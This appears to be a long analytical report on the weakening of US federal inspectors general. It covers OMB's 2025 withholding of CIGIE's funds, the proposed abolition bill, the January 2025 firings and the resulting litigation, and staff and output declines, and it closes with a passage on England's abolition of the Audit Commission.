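In mid-2025 CIGIE's members were 72 inspectors general and six other officials, two of them from OMB. The members elect an inspector general as chair, while OMB's deputy director for management is executive chair. According to CIGIE's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2026, the council had 34 permanent posts, 14 of them in training, and relied on staff from member offices to fill its committees.

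Much of the council's work is offering services that a small office would struggle to provide for itself. Its three academies enrolled more than 10,600 people in classes and events in fiscal 2024. It runs Oversight.gov, which holds more than 30,000 reports from inspector general offices. By May 2025 it also hosted the public websites of 27 offices, and 18 more were interested. An office on the shared platform could manage its pages independently of the agency it audits.

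CIGIE also speaks for the inspectors general as a group. It is hard for one of them to speak out alone, because the president can dismiss them. John Roth, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, gives an example in *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs*, a commentary for the Project on Government Oversight (POGO). In 2015 Justice Department lawyers issued an opinion that narrowed the inspectors general's access to agency records. CIGIE organised a letter to Congress with more than 60 signatures, which the Obama administration did not clear. Congress restored the access the next year.

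The council asked for $22.5 million for fiscal 2026. Only $1.85 million of that was a direct appropriation, with $850,000 for Oversight.gov and $1 million for data analysis. Most of the rest comes from the members. Each office includes its share in its own budget request, Congress appropriates the money to the office, and the council collects it. The contributions total $15.3 million a year, or about 39 cents of every $100 the offices receive. Tuition and other fees bring in about $2 million more.

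CIGIE collects the contributions in the second half of one fiscal year and spends them in the next. Until then, it holds them in a revolving fund, an account that keeps what it collects and whose money does not expire. A large balance on October 1 is therefore mostly the budget for the fiscal year that begins that day. For example, CIGIE expected to open fiscal 2027 with $19 million, of which only $3.9 million was an emergency reserve.

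### From the notice to the release

In a letter on September 27, 2025, CIGIE told four House and Senate committees that OMB had decided not to release its money for the new fiscal year. CIGIE wrote that it would have to "cease our statutorily mandated functions and furlough 25 permanent employees", as quoted in the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*.

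On Monday Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, the Republican chairs of the Senate's appropriations and judiciary committees, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. Both had championed the 2008 law that created CIGIE. They asked him to say by October 3 who had made the decision, on what legal authority, and when OMB would release the money (Office of Senator Grassley, 2025). OMB staff had told them that the decision might be part of a review of the council's work. The senators did not see why a review required a shutdown, and offered to discuss reforms while the council stayed open.

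The senators' protest also covered PRAC, the pandemic relief committee within CIGIE. PRAC had told them that OMB had not released its fiscal 2026 money either, less than three months after Congress extended the committee's life.

CIGIE closed on October 1. Much of the government closed the same day because Congress had not passed its spending laws, but CIGIE's money did not depend on those laws. *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog council* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, joined the objections. Comer later wrote the version of the abolition bill that the committee approved.

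The closure took the council's services offline, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which opened a lawsuit over the withholding. Those services included Oversight.gov, the council's own site (ignet.gov), and the websites it hosted for other offices, with their hotline and whistleblower links. Joining the shared platform had made 27 offices less dependent on the agencies they audited, but it also made them all depend on OMB releasing a single fund.

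The harm is hard to separate from that of the government shutdown, which covered 43 of the 48 days. But CIGIE had money that could have kept the hotlines and reports online throughout.

The shutdown ended on November 12 with a spending law that also barred agencies from cutting jobs until January 30, 2026. On the morning of November 18, an OMB official approved the council's first apportionment of the year. Its terms are public because Congress requires OMB to post apportionments within two days. OMB had stopped posting them, and a federal court ordered it to resume.

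| CIGIE's fund on November 18, 2025 | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Carried over from contributions and fees | 24,602,000 |
| Carried over from direct appropriations | 2,959,000 |
| Total | 27,561,000 |
| Released for use | 4,287,000 |
| Put off until fiscal 2027 | 23,274,000 |

OMB released $4.3 million, about 16% of the balance, besides whatever the new spending law provided automatically. CIGIE could use the $4.3 million for salaries and expenses, or for payments that the law required, but only until January 30. OMB scheduled the other $23.3 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

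Over the 74 days from its release to the end of January, the money was equivalent to about $21 million a year, close to what the council had planned to spend. The end date was a bigger problem than the amount, because managers had to hire, sign contracts and schedule courses without knowing whether there would be any money in February. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit believe that several employees had already left by mid-December. CIGIE was still operating in the summer of 2026, so OMB must have released more money.

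The November release did not cover PRAC, whose appropriations are in separate accounts. PRAC also survived, but it is unclear when OMB released its money. If the interruption had lasted longer, PRAC could have lost the data centre it had built to detect fraud. The board that oversaw the 2009 economic stimulus had built a similar centre, the Recovery Operations Center, to analyse more than $800 billion in spending. In 2015 GAO urged the administration and Congress to preserve the centre's capabilities, but it closed with the board that September. Five years later, PRAC had to build a new one during the pandemic.

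### Why OMB could block money already collected

Congress had appropriated the money to the member offices, which had paid it to CIGIE as contributions. The money had no expiry date, but OMB still had to apportion it before CIGIE could spend it. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who commits more than OMB has released breaks the law, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can face prosecution. The rule also covers money that never expires, and OMB must apportion unspent balances again each year. CIGIE's managers therefore could not simply keep paying staff and argue with OMB later.

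The council is more exposed to OMB than an ordinary inspector general's office, because OMB must release the council's money twice. OMB first releases the appropriation of, say, the Labor Department's inspector general. After that office pays its contribution, OMB must release the money again from the council's fund. Collecting contributions a year ahead protects the council when Congress is late with a spending law, but not when OMB withholds the money.

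### OMB's reason and the replies

OMB published no formal decision. Its spokesman told CBS News that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", and that the public would stop paying for it. CBS News' *Trump administration to defund federal watchdog council* gives no examples from OMB of such conduct.

OMB's reason does not fit its action well. It complained about individual inspectors general, but it closed the council and left their offices alone. The closure also took down the online form for reporting misconduct by inspectors general to the council's Integrity Committee, one of the few places where anyone could formally report corruption among them.

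Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general at the Interior Department and former chair of the council, warned that the remaining inspectors general would be isolated. He also alleged that the administration was punishing CIGIE for reviewing the conduct of an inspector general appointed in Trump's first term. Mike Ware, the former inspector general at the Small Business Administration, expected the loss of shared data tools and training to hurt as much as the loss of websites. Trump had removed both men in January 2025, so neither is a neutral witness, and Greenblatt's claim about the motive remains unproven. Ware's points about websites and training are easier to accept because they match the council's account of its services.

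### The lawsuit

On December 17, 2025, three whistleblower and oversight groups sued OMB and Vought in federal court in Maryland. They were Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the Government Accountability Project and POGO. CIGIE had reopened by then, but the groups were challenging the January cut-off and the $23.3 million that OMB had put off. They argue that OMB may not close a body that Congress created, or give it less than its full funding, for reasons with no basis in statute.

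The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the case as ongoing. Its copy of the docket stops on December 19, 2025, two days after the filing, and contains no ruling.

### The Integrity Committee

Republicans on the House Oversight Committee had a separate, older dispute with CIGIE over how it polices its own members. CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles non-criminal complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. Its members are inspectors general, plus one official each from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics.

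A programme manager sorts complaints sent through the website and by email. Lawyers from the Integrity Committee, the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees from retaliation, then check whether either agency should take the case. The committee meets about every three weeks, and can close a case, ask for more information or order an investigation. It has no investigators, so it has to find an inspector general's office willing to investigate and then reimburse that office. The committee writes the final report, and the president or agency head who appointed the official decides what to do.

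Between October 2020 and March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. GAO examined the process in *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) at the request of Comer and three other House Republicans.

The most serious finding was that investigations overran the 150 days the law allows. The five that GAO examined closely, of the 15 investigations, had taken between 427 and 1,246 days. Committee officials blamed the difficulty of finding offices that would volunteer and then treat the work as a priority. The committee also knew little about what those offices were doing, since 37 of the 90 monthly updates they owed it were missing. It had never refused to pay one of their bills, although some included almost no detail.

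In four of the five cases the committee's conclusions differed from those of the office that had investigated. In two of them the committee cleared an official on a charge that the investigators had upheld, and its report did not explain the difference. In one of these the investigators had found that the official lacked candour, but the committee attributed this to the four years between the events and the investigation, which suggests that delay can weaken a case.

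When complaints arrive, the committee's rules require a lawyer to check any that the programme manager considers frivolous. The chair dropped that check in January 2021 without recording the decision, which left one employee to dismiss complaints alone.

CIGIE was not responsible for all of the delay. GAO estimated that 76% of cases missed at least one early deadline, most often because a representative of the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel took longer than the seven business days allowed. The committee had three full-time staff, an attorney on loan and a planned budget of $1.3 million. CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which would repair the committee and leave it in place.

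### The sponsors' case

On July 1, 2026, the same four Republicans set out the findings in a letter to CIGIE's chair, Cheryl Mason. The House Oversight Committee (2026) said it had to consider every option, including taking away the council's duty to investigate inspectors general.

The letter overstates GAO's findings in two places. It says the Integrity Committee "regularly" misses the updates it owes Congress on late investigations, but GAO found 10 of 73 missing and judged that the committee had generally kept Congress informed. It also refers to "the five investigations completed" in the period, when there were 15 and GAO had warned that its findings on the five it reviewed could not be generalized to the rest. The main complaint is still fair, since an accused official and the person who complained may both wait more than three years for an answer.

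Some critics also think the committee is biased. The Daily Signal's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* describes allegations that it singled out Joseph Cuffari, Trump's appointee as inspector general at Homeland Security, after he criticised the Biden administration's border policies. GAO tested whether the committee followed its rules and deadlines, so its findings do little to show whether the committee is biased.

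The letter gave CIGIE until July 15 to respond. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9725, which would abolish the council, followed on July 16. Its sponsor, Clay Higgins, had signed the letter. Supporters of the bill cited GAO's findings, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026), but the sponsors already wanted to abolish the council before GAO reported those findings. A draft of Higgins's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2025* (2025), is stamped May 8, 2025, a year before GAO finished its work and almost five months before OMB closed the council.

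### What H.R. 9725 would do

In late July the House Oversight Committee voted 23 to 20 to approve Comer's rewritten version of the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026) would abolish CIGIE one year after becoming law and end the jobs of any staff who did not move with a transferred function. It gives OMB more than Higgins's draft did.

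| CIGIE's function or asset | Higgins's draft | Comer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for the workforce | OMB | OMB |
| Standards for inspections | Head of GAO | OMB |
| Disputes over which office has jurisdiction | OMB | OMB |
| Oversight.gov | No provision | OMB |
| Training | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers |
| Balance of the fund | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers |
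| Misconduct complaints against inspectors general | No provision | No provision |

OMB would get most of the duties but not the fund. Comer's version also deletes the requirement that inspectors general budget for the council, the source of the $15.3 million a year. OMB would have to run Oversight.gov from existing resources or ask Congress for money. The bill would also move PRAC out of the council and let the president choose PRAC's chair, whom the chair of CIGIE now chooses.

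The bill abolishes every CIGIE function it does not reassign, including the Integrity Committee's work. The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes by inspectors general, and the Office of Special Counsel could still take up retaliation against employees. Other misconduct, such as gross waste or abuse of authority, would be left to the president or agency head, who may have their own reasons to protect or remove an inspector general. The sponsors offer evidence that the committee investigates too slowly, but their bill would end its investigations altogether. A small permanent staff of investigators would address the delays much more directly.

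### The objections

Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general, including Paul Martin, whom Trump had dismissed from USAID, urged the House committee to reject the bill. They accepted that Congress could improve the system but thought this bill would damage its credibility. Six advocacy groups, including the three that had sued OMB, also opposed it, according to CREW's *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE*.

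Their best argument is that OMB would have a conflict of interest, because it is part of the White House and its decisions affect every programme that inspectors general examine. In its letter to the House committee, POGO argued that federal oversight has to be independent of the White House as well as of the agencies. Under the bill, OMB would mediate when two offices disagreed over who should audit a programme, even one in which the White House had a stake. The concern is more than theoretical, because OMB had already closed the council once, in 2025, and called inspectors general corrupt.

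Some of the other objections are weaker. Roth warned that Congress would lose information if OMB supervised the inspectors general's reports, but the bill does not change their duty to report to Congress. American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) points out that OMB has no expertise in training criminal investigators. Comer's version gives that job to the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, which have housed the inspectors general's investigator academy since 1994. The objection is stronger for auditors, whose work is very different from what the centres usually teach.

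Roth's example of the 2015 letter points to a loss that would be harder to repair. Inspectors general could still write to Congress together, but they would have no organisation of their own to draft the letter and collect signatures. OMB could not do this for them, because it works for the president, whose policy they might be opposing.

### Where the bill stands

As of September 24, 2026, House leaders had not scheduled a full House vote, according to American Oversight. That month, a panel of former council leaders proposed its own reforms to the council, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*.

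The House has been more willing to keep PRAC's tools. In June it passed the Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act by 240 votes to 181, with 28 Democrats in favour. According to FedScoop's *Fraud-focused bills passed by House follow ‘DOGE playbook,’ privacy experts warn*, the bill would make PRAC's data analysis permanent and create a new inspector general for fraud at the Treasury, outside CIGIE. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the Oversight Committee, supported making the analysis permanent but objected that the new official would sit inside the agency that runs the payments. Nearly all inspectors general sit inside the agencies they oversee. It is more unusual that this one would not belong to CIGIE, which sets the others' standards.

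H.R. 9725 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it first. IBTimes UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026) reported on December 3 that Democrats will take control of the next Congress. The sponsors would then have to start again in the minority. If the bill lapses, CIGIE will keep its functions and its fund, but it will still need OMB's approval each year to spend the money.

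## Cabinet departments: fewer staff and fewer reports under unchanged powers

OMB closed the inspectors general's council by withholding its money. The inspectors general's offices in the Cabinet departments stayed open and kept all their powers under the Inspector General Act. But President Trump removed most of their leaders, and by May 2026 the average office had lost almost a fifth of its staff.

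### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general with a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary and docket of the lawsuit that followed.

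The evidence best supports a count of 18 inspectors general removed in January 2025 and one more in February, when Trump dismissed the inspector general of USAID. Early press reports put the number at 17, and coverage of the court case has mostly kept that figure. Mark Greenblatt, who lost the Interior Department post, counts 18 in an article for The Hill. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing later in 2025 said 19, which probably includes the USAID dismissal. Some totals also include officials who lost their roles later. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*, for example, adds at least three whom Trump demoted or replaced during the year.

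A president can legally dismiss a Cabinet department's inspector general, and Ronald Reagan removed every inspector general when he took office. But the 2008 and 2022 amendments require the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with "detailed and case-specific reasons". Reason (2025) traces the 2022 wording partly to Trump's abrupt removal in 2020 of an inspector general who was due to oversee pandemic spending.

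The 30 days give Congress time to question the reasons for a removal while the inspector general is still in office. To protect work in progress, the acting inspector general must also report to Congress within 15 days of a removal on the office's projects under way when the removal took place, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

In January 2025 Congress received neither notice of the dismissals nor reasons for them. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for both, and CBS News reported that they still had no response when a court ruled on the dismissals that September. The White House called the dismissed officials as a group "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but the law requires reasons specific to each.

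### A violation without reinstatement

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February 2025. They had served at the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and at the Small Business Administration. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, let them return to work, and award back pay.

On September 24, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate anyone, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another ordinary remedy could not repair later. The plaintiffs had lost only 30 days in their posts through the missing notice. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress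 the notice and lawfully removed them a month later.

Reyes did not decide the government's argument that the notice rule itself intrudes on the president's constitutional powers. She also put off the claim for back pay because the Supreme Court was about to rule on a related case, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). She restarted the lawsuit in July 2026 and told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

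Reyes had to measure the harm to the officeholders, since they were the ones suing. But the notice rule mainly serves Congress, which lost its chance to object in time. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, but as non-parties they could not ask for a remedy of their own. Unless the court awards back pay, the administration will have faced very few consequences for breaking the rule.

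### The case for removal at will, and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The constitutional argument for the president starts from Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one person. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials act on the president's behalf, and voters hold the president responsible for what those officials do. On this view, the president can be responsible only for officials the president can dismiss. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, applied the argument to the inspectors general in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). He wrote that removal at will is "the overwhelming default rule" and that its narrow exceptions do not cover the plaintiffs.

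The objection is that an inspector general's main job is to tell Congress what the executive branch is doing wrong, and an official whom the president can dismiss for a critical report has reason to soften it. Congress then learns less, and voters have less information with which to judge the president.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted the president's side of the general argument by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. The law allowed presidents to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump had claimed none of these. The Court struck down the restriction and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority relied on the text of Article II, a 1789 decision by the first Congress that presidents could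 remove department heads, and a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster. The three dissenters answered that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the founders' generation disagreed about it.

The president could already dismiss a Cabinet department's inspector general without cause, but the decision makes it much harder for Congress to require cause. Supporters of such a requirement could argue that inspectors general hold little executive power because they write no binding rules and decide no cases. But they subpoena and investigate private companies, and the Court listed investigating businesses among the commission's executive tasks.

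The notice rule is still in doubt, although it does not limit the grounds for removal and only requires 30 days' notice and an explanation. Lawfare (2025) called it "a good bet" that the Supreme Court would reject the combination of notice and reasons, and *Slaughter* makes that outcome more likely. Reyes may be the first judge to decide the question.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not directly address "inferior officers", officials who work under a supervisor below the president. Earlier decisions had let Congress protect some of these officers when a department head appointed them, and lower courts have so far followed those decisions. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes the first such ruling, in July. In October another judge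 held that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed a federal prosecutor, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. If higher courts agree, the inspectors general of smaller agencies, whom agency heads appoint, could keep some protection. Those in the Cabinet departments, whom the president appoints, have a weaker claim.

### Fewer audits and investigations

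The best evidence on the offices' output is the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), by Jaron León and Chris Piper, updated on August 12, 2026. It draws on the offices' half-yearly reports to Congress. For each Cabinet department with figures, it compares the numbers of audit reports and investigative reports issued between October 2025 and March 2026, the first half of fiscal 2026, with the averages for 2020 to 2024. It also compares staff numbers for December 2024 and May 31, 2026, using federal personnel data. The Partnership has criticised Trump's cuts to the federal workforce, but both sets of data are public, so others can check the counts.

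Inspector general offices in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports on average than before. Eleven offices issued fewer and two issued more. Investigative reports fell 25% on average, with declines at eight of 11 departments. The average office's staff was 19% smaller. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

| Inspector general's office | Staff, December 2024 to May 2026 | Investigative reports, compared with 2020–2024 |
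|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% |

The federal shutdown complicates the comparison, because it closed much of the government for 43 of the 182 days in the half-year and nothing similar happened between 2020 and 2024. An office that did no work during the shutdown and kept its usual pace otherwise would have produced about 24% less, which is close to the whole average fall in investigative reports. Few offices can have stopped completely, though, because a full stop and a 19% smaller staff would together have cut output by about 38%, well beyond the falls León and Piper found. The shutdown probably explains part of the average decline, but the data do not show how much.

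The shutdown explains the gap between departments less well, because it affected all of them. Investigative reports fell by more than half at Treasury, Education and Housing, while the average fell by a quarter. Even if all three had stopped work for 43 days, staff losses and the shutdown together would account for falls of 43% to 47%, but the actual falls were 54% to 59%. León and Piper suggest that investigations suffer first because most are discretionary, whereas the law requires some audits. This doesn't fit the Education Department, where audit reports fell by 66%, more than investigative reports did.

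Three offices out of 11 are too few to establish how much output an office loses for each person who leaves. The offices that lost the most staff had also lost their inspectors general, and some of their departments were shrinking or changing at the same time. The averages also seem to weight every department equally, so a small office such as Education's counts as much as the Pentagon's. If so, "15% fewer" does not mean that the Cabinet offices together issued 15% fewer reports.

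Report counts also don't measure the size or quality of the work. León and Piper acknowledge that a report on one facility counts the same as one on a whole department, though they see little reason to think the offices moved to fewer, more ambitious projects. They revised their audit figures for Veterans Affairs after comments on which kind of report to count. Counts can hide a decline, as they did at USAID's inspector general.

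The value of the missing work is harder to estimate. The four offices with the largest falls had reported 200 arrests, 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered in the second half of fiscal 2024. Halving the number of reports would not necessarily halve those results, and many of the losses would appear only years later, when the unopened cases would have reached court.

The reports to Congress also came out later. Those for the half-year ending in September 2025 took an average of 106 days to reach the public, compared with 53 days between 2020 and 2024. The shutdown fell in the weeks when offices prepare these reports, and delays returned to normal at most departments in the next round. The average doesn't show whether inspectors general or agency heads were responsible, because agency heads have 30 days to send a report to Congress and 60 more to publish it.

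### How staff fell while funding held

Congress had not cut the offices' average funding since fiscal 2024, although Trump asked it to. But an appropriation sets what an office may spend and does not require anyone to fill its posts. *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's April 2026 analysis for the Partnership, says the administration can shrink an office without Congress by laying people off, paying them to leave, or leaving vacancies unfilled. The average Cabinet inspector general's office lost 10% of its staff in Trump's first year, and Treasury's lost 30%. The Partnership does not say how much of the loss came from each method.

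Leaving posts empty is the easiest of the three to do and the hardest for Congress to notice, because it may require no announcement, whereas layoffs involve formal procedures that affected staff can challenge. Rising pay may also have contributed, since a flat budget supports fewer people each year, but it would account for only a few of the 19 percentage points.

Inspectors general have the legal right to hire their own staff, but using it against the administration's wishes takes a leader who feels secure. By April 2026, more than 70% of the inspector general posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant, compared with 32% when Trump took office. Piper found that the five departmental offices facing the deepest combined cuts all had vacant top posts and no nominee, and concludes that the cuts were "systematic, not random". The pattern could also arise if offices without a permanent head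 were worse at keeping staff and defending their budgets, and both explanations may be true.

Piper also urges Congress to watch for impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. OMB had already withheld such money from the inspectors general's council.

### The 2027 budget request

Trump's budget for fiscal 2027, released in April 2026, would give Cabinet inspectors general 12% less on average than they received in 2024. The Interior and Justice Departments' offices would each lose 28% and Commerce's 21%. Defense would lose 6%, State 4%, and Health and Human Services 2%. In the previous four months, the Senate had confirmed Trump's nominees for inspector general at Defense and at Health and Human Services. This fits the suspicion that the administration treats offices led by its appointees more leniently, but two departments are weak evidence.

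The administration expected the offices' staff to fall by a further 9% by the end of fiscal 2027. The offices had already reached that level by May 2026, 16 months early and before Congress had decided on the request. The plan for the Justice Department's office was to lose more than 140 people, or 27% of its staff.

One of the budget protections that Congress enacted in 2008 worked as intended here. The Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress, using the statutory phrase, that a 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" the office's work and that OMB had not followed the office's request. The disclosure gives Congress a reason to restore the money, but no power to make the administration fill the posts that money would fund.

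At Homeland Security, the budget request would cut 85 full-time posts and nearly $22 million from the inspector general's office compared with fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. It would save $18.5 million on staff and $8.1 million by ending contracts for work such as digital forensics, data analysis and cybersecurity testing, with small increases elsewhere. According to the budget documents, the staff cuts will affect the office's capacity to oversee the department and carry out audits that Congress requests.

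The department's own budget would grow at the same time, by 5.7% to $118.4 billion under the request, in addition to more than $190 billion from the 2025 tax and spending law. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the inspector general's budget should grow in proportion. It need not grow exactly in proportion, but it is difficult to justify shrinking the office while the department spends so much more.

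### Homeland Security's complaint about access

Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, kept his job in January 2025. Trump had appointed him in his first term, and some conservatives had defended him against investigation by the inspectors general's council. In a letter to congressional committees on March 2, 2026, Cuffari complained that the department's leaders had obstructed his office and blocked its access to information. *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites the letter when discussing access to a personnel-security system that holds information about the department's employees and contractors.

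Cuffari enclosed correspondence from James Percival, the department's general counsel, who rejected the charge. Percival wrote that he would regard any notice to Congress of denied access as "in bad faith and bordering on a material misrepresentation". The two men evidently disagreed about whether the department had denied access, and an outsider cannot tell from the letters who was right. An inspector general cannot subpoena the agency, so reporting to Congress is one of the few remedies left, and it becomes riskier to use when the department's lawyer treats the report as misconduct.

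Cuffari's background makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. The office's half-yearly report for the period ending in September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows. The office blamed government shutdowns, which interrupted its funding three times during fiscal 2026. The next report had not appeared by mid-August.

In a similar dispute at the Education Department, acting inspector general René Rocque told Congress that officials were stonewalling an inquiry into the effects of the department's staff cuts. Trump later replaced Rocque. The law allows this if the successor already works in an inspector general's office and Congress receives 30 days' notice with reasons. The replacement could discourage other acting inspectors general from reporting obstruction, though its timing does not prove retaliation.

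### Inspectors general and the anti-fraud campaign

By April 2026 the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's nominees for inspector general, most of whom had worked in one of his administrations, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget*. Cheryl Mason, for example, was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before she became that department's inspector general. Two of the appointees have drawn criticism for working closely with the administration's campaign against fraud.

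On May 13, 2026, T. March Bell, the inspector general at Health and Human Services, wrote to every state attorney general about the Medicaid Fraud Control Units. These state teams prosecute fraud against Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Vice President Vance announced the letters at a press conference the same day, along with a decision to defer $1.3 billion in Medicaid payments to California. On June 4 the co-chair of Vance's anti-fraud task force announced that Bell had refused to recertify Hawaii's unit, according to the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *The Administration Weaponizes Fraud Against Medicaid* (2026).

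Greenblatt criticized the letters in The Daily Beast. The Inspector General Act bars agencies from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to inspectors general, because an official who helps to run a policy cannot later judge it impartially. Greenblatt accused Bell of violating the Act, and said that Bell's praise for Trump's and Vance's leadership in the letters identified the office with the people it is supposed to oversee.

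Bell has a good answer to the first charge, because federal law gave his office the job of overseeing these units long before he arrived. Kusserow (2026), in *OIG Letter Regarding State Medicaid Fraud Control Units*, notes that the letters cite that authority. Bell wrote to Oregon that the goal of the process had not changed and that this administration simply took it seriously (*HHS OIG letter to Attorney General of Oregon re MFCU Oversight*, 2026). The second charge is harder to answer, because Vance's task force is now publicising the inspector general's decisions as its own achievements. An audit by Bell of the task force, or of the payments withheld from California, would therefore have little credibility with the states.

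Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's inspector general and a former Republican congressman, went further. He and the acting secretary of labor jointly directed banks to freeze nearly $1 billion in unspent money linked to pandemic unemployment fraud. Inspectors general ordinarily work to recover stolen benefits, and speed matters when the money can disappear. But by acting with the secretary, D'Esposito took part in a departmental decision that his auditors might need to examine.

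D'Esposito is open about his politics. In Bloomberg Law's *Labor Inspector General D'Esposito Bucks Impartiality Standards* (2026), he said, "I'm never going to shy away from the fact that I'm a conservative Republican", and described working closely with Vance. He maintains that his conduct in office is apolitical, and in *Inspector General Mission* he promised an office with "No fear. No favoritism." Open loyalties may even be preferable to hidden ones, since readers can allow for them. The administration accused the inspectors general it dismissed of secret partisanship.

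The disagreement is about which kind of wrongdoing an inspector general is meant to find. An inspector general allied with the administration may be very effective against dishonest claimants, contractors and clinics, and the money recovered would raise the office's reported monetary impact. The alliance matters more when the suspect is a senior official or the failing policy belongs to the White House. If the office wrote no reports on those subjects, its monetary totals would not show the omission.

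In April 2026 the advocacy group CREW asked CIGIE to investigate D'Esposito. *CIGIE must investigate potential ethics violations by Labor IG D’Esposito* cites his political statements and reports that he had considered running for his old seat in Congress. CIGIE's Integrity Committee handles such complaints, and its investigations have been slow.

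## England: abolishing the Audit Commission and what followed

In March 2015 the British government closed the Audit Commission, which had overseen the audit of English councils for three decades. Parliament had passed a law to abolish it, so the Commission lost its legal powers as well as its staff, whereas the American offices that shrank in 2025 kept their powers. Councils still had a legal duty to have their accounts audited every year, but eight years later auditors finished 1% of those audits on time.

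### What the Commission did

The Audit Commission started in 1983. It appointed the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and most local health bodies, set their fees, and wrote the code of practice they followed. Its in-house practice, the fifth largest audit practice in the country, did about 70% of the audits, and private firms did the rest. The Commission also inspected and rated council services, published research on value for money, and compared the records of different public bodies to find fraud.

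The Audit Commission employed about 2,000 people and did not depend much on the Treasury. Kaffash, writing in the trade magazine Public Finance, put its income in 2009-10 at £213 million, of which £183 million came from fees charged to local bodies and £28 million from government grants. A city the size of Manchester or Bristol paid about £500,000 a year for audit, inspection and research together.

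### The decision and the promised savings

On August 13, 2010, three months after a coalition government took office, the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, announced that the Commission would close. Staff learned of it by email that day, and one source said the news came "completely out of the blue", according to BBC News' *Eric Pickles announces plans to scrap Audit Commission*.

Pickles thought the Commission had become a "creature of the Whitehall state" that judged councils against central government's targets instead of reporting to residents. Under his plan, councils would choose their own auditors from competing firms, and "an army of armchair auditors" would check councils' published spending. The government promised savings of £50 million a year in its announcement, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission in new era of town hall transparency* (2010). The Commission's chairman,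 Michael O'Higgins, rejected the criticisms.

Most of the complaints were about inspection, which took up councils' time and money because they had to fill in forms. The government ended inspection in 2010 without changing who appointed auditors, so replacing the Commission as the buyer of audits needed a separate justification. The argument was that competition and local choice would reduce costs.

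The forecast savings grew as the closure approached. *New chairman appointed to close down the Audit Commission*, another government announcement, put them at £650 million over five years. By March 2014 the figure was £1.2 billion over ten years, and Pickles raised it to £1.35 billion in *Local audit*, a statement to Parliament in March 2015. These were ministers' own forecasts, and they combined savings from ending inspections and from cheaper audits.

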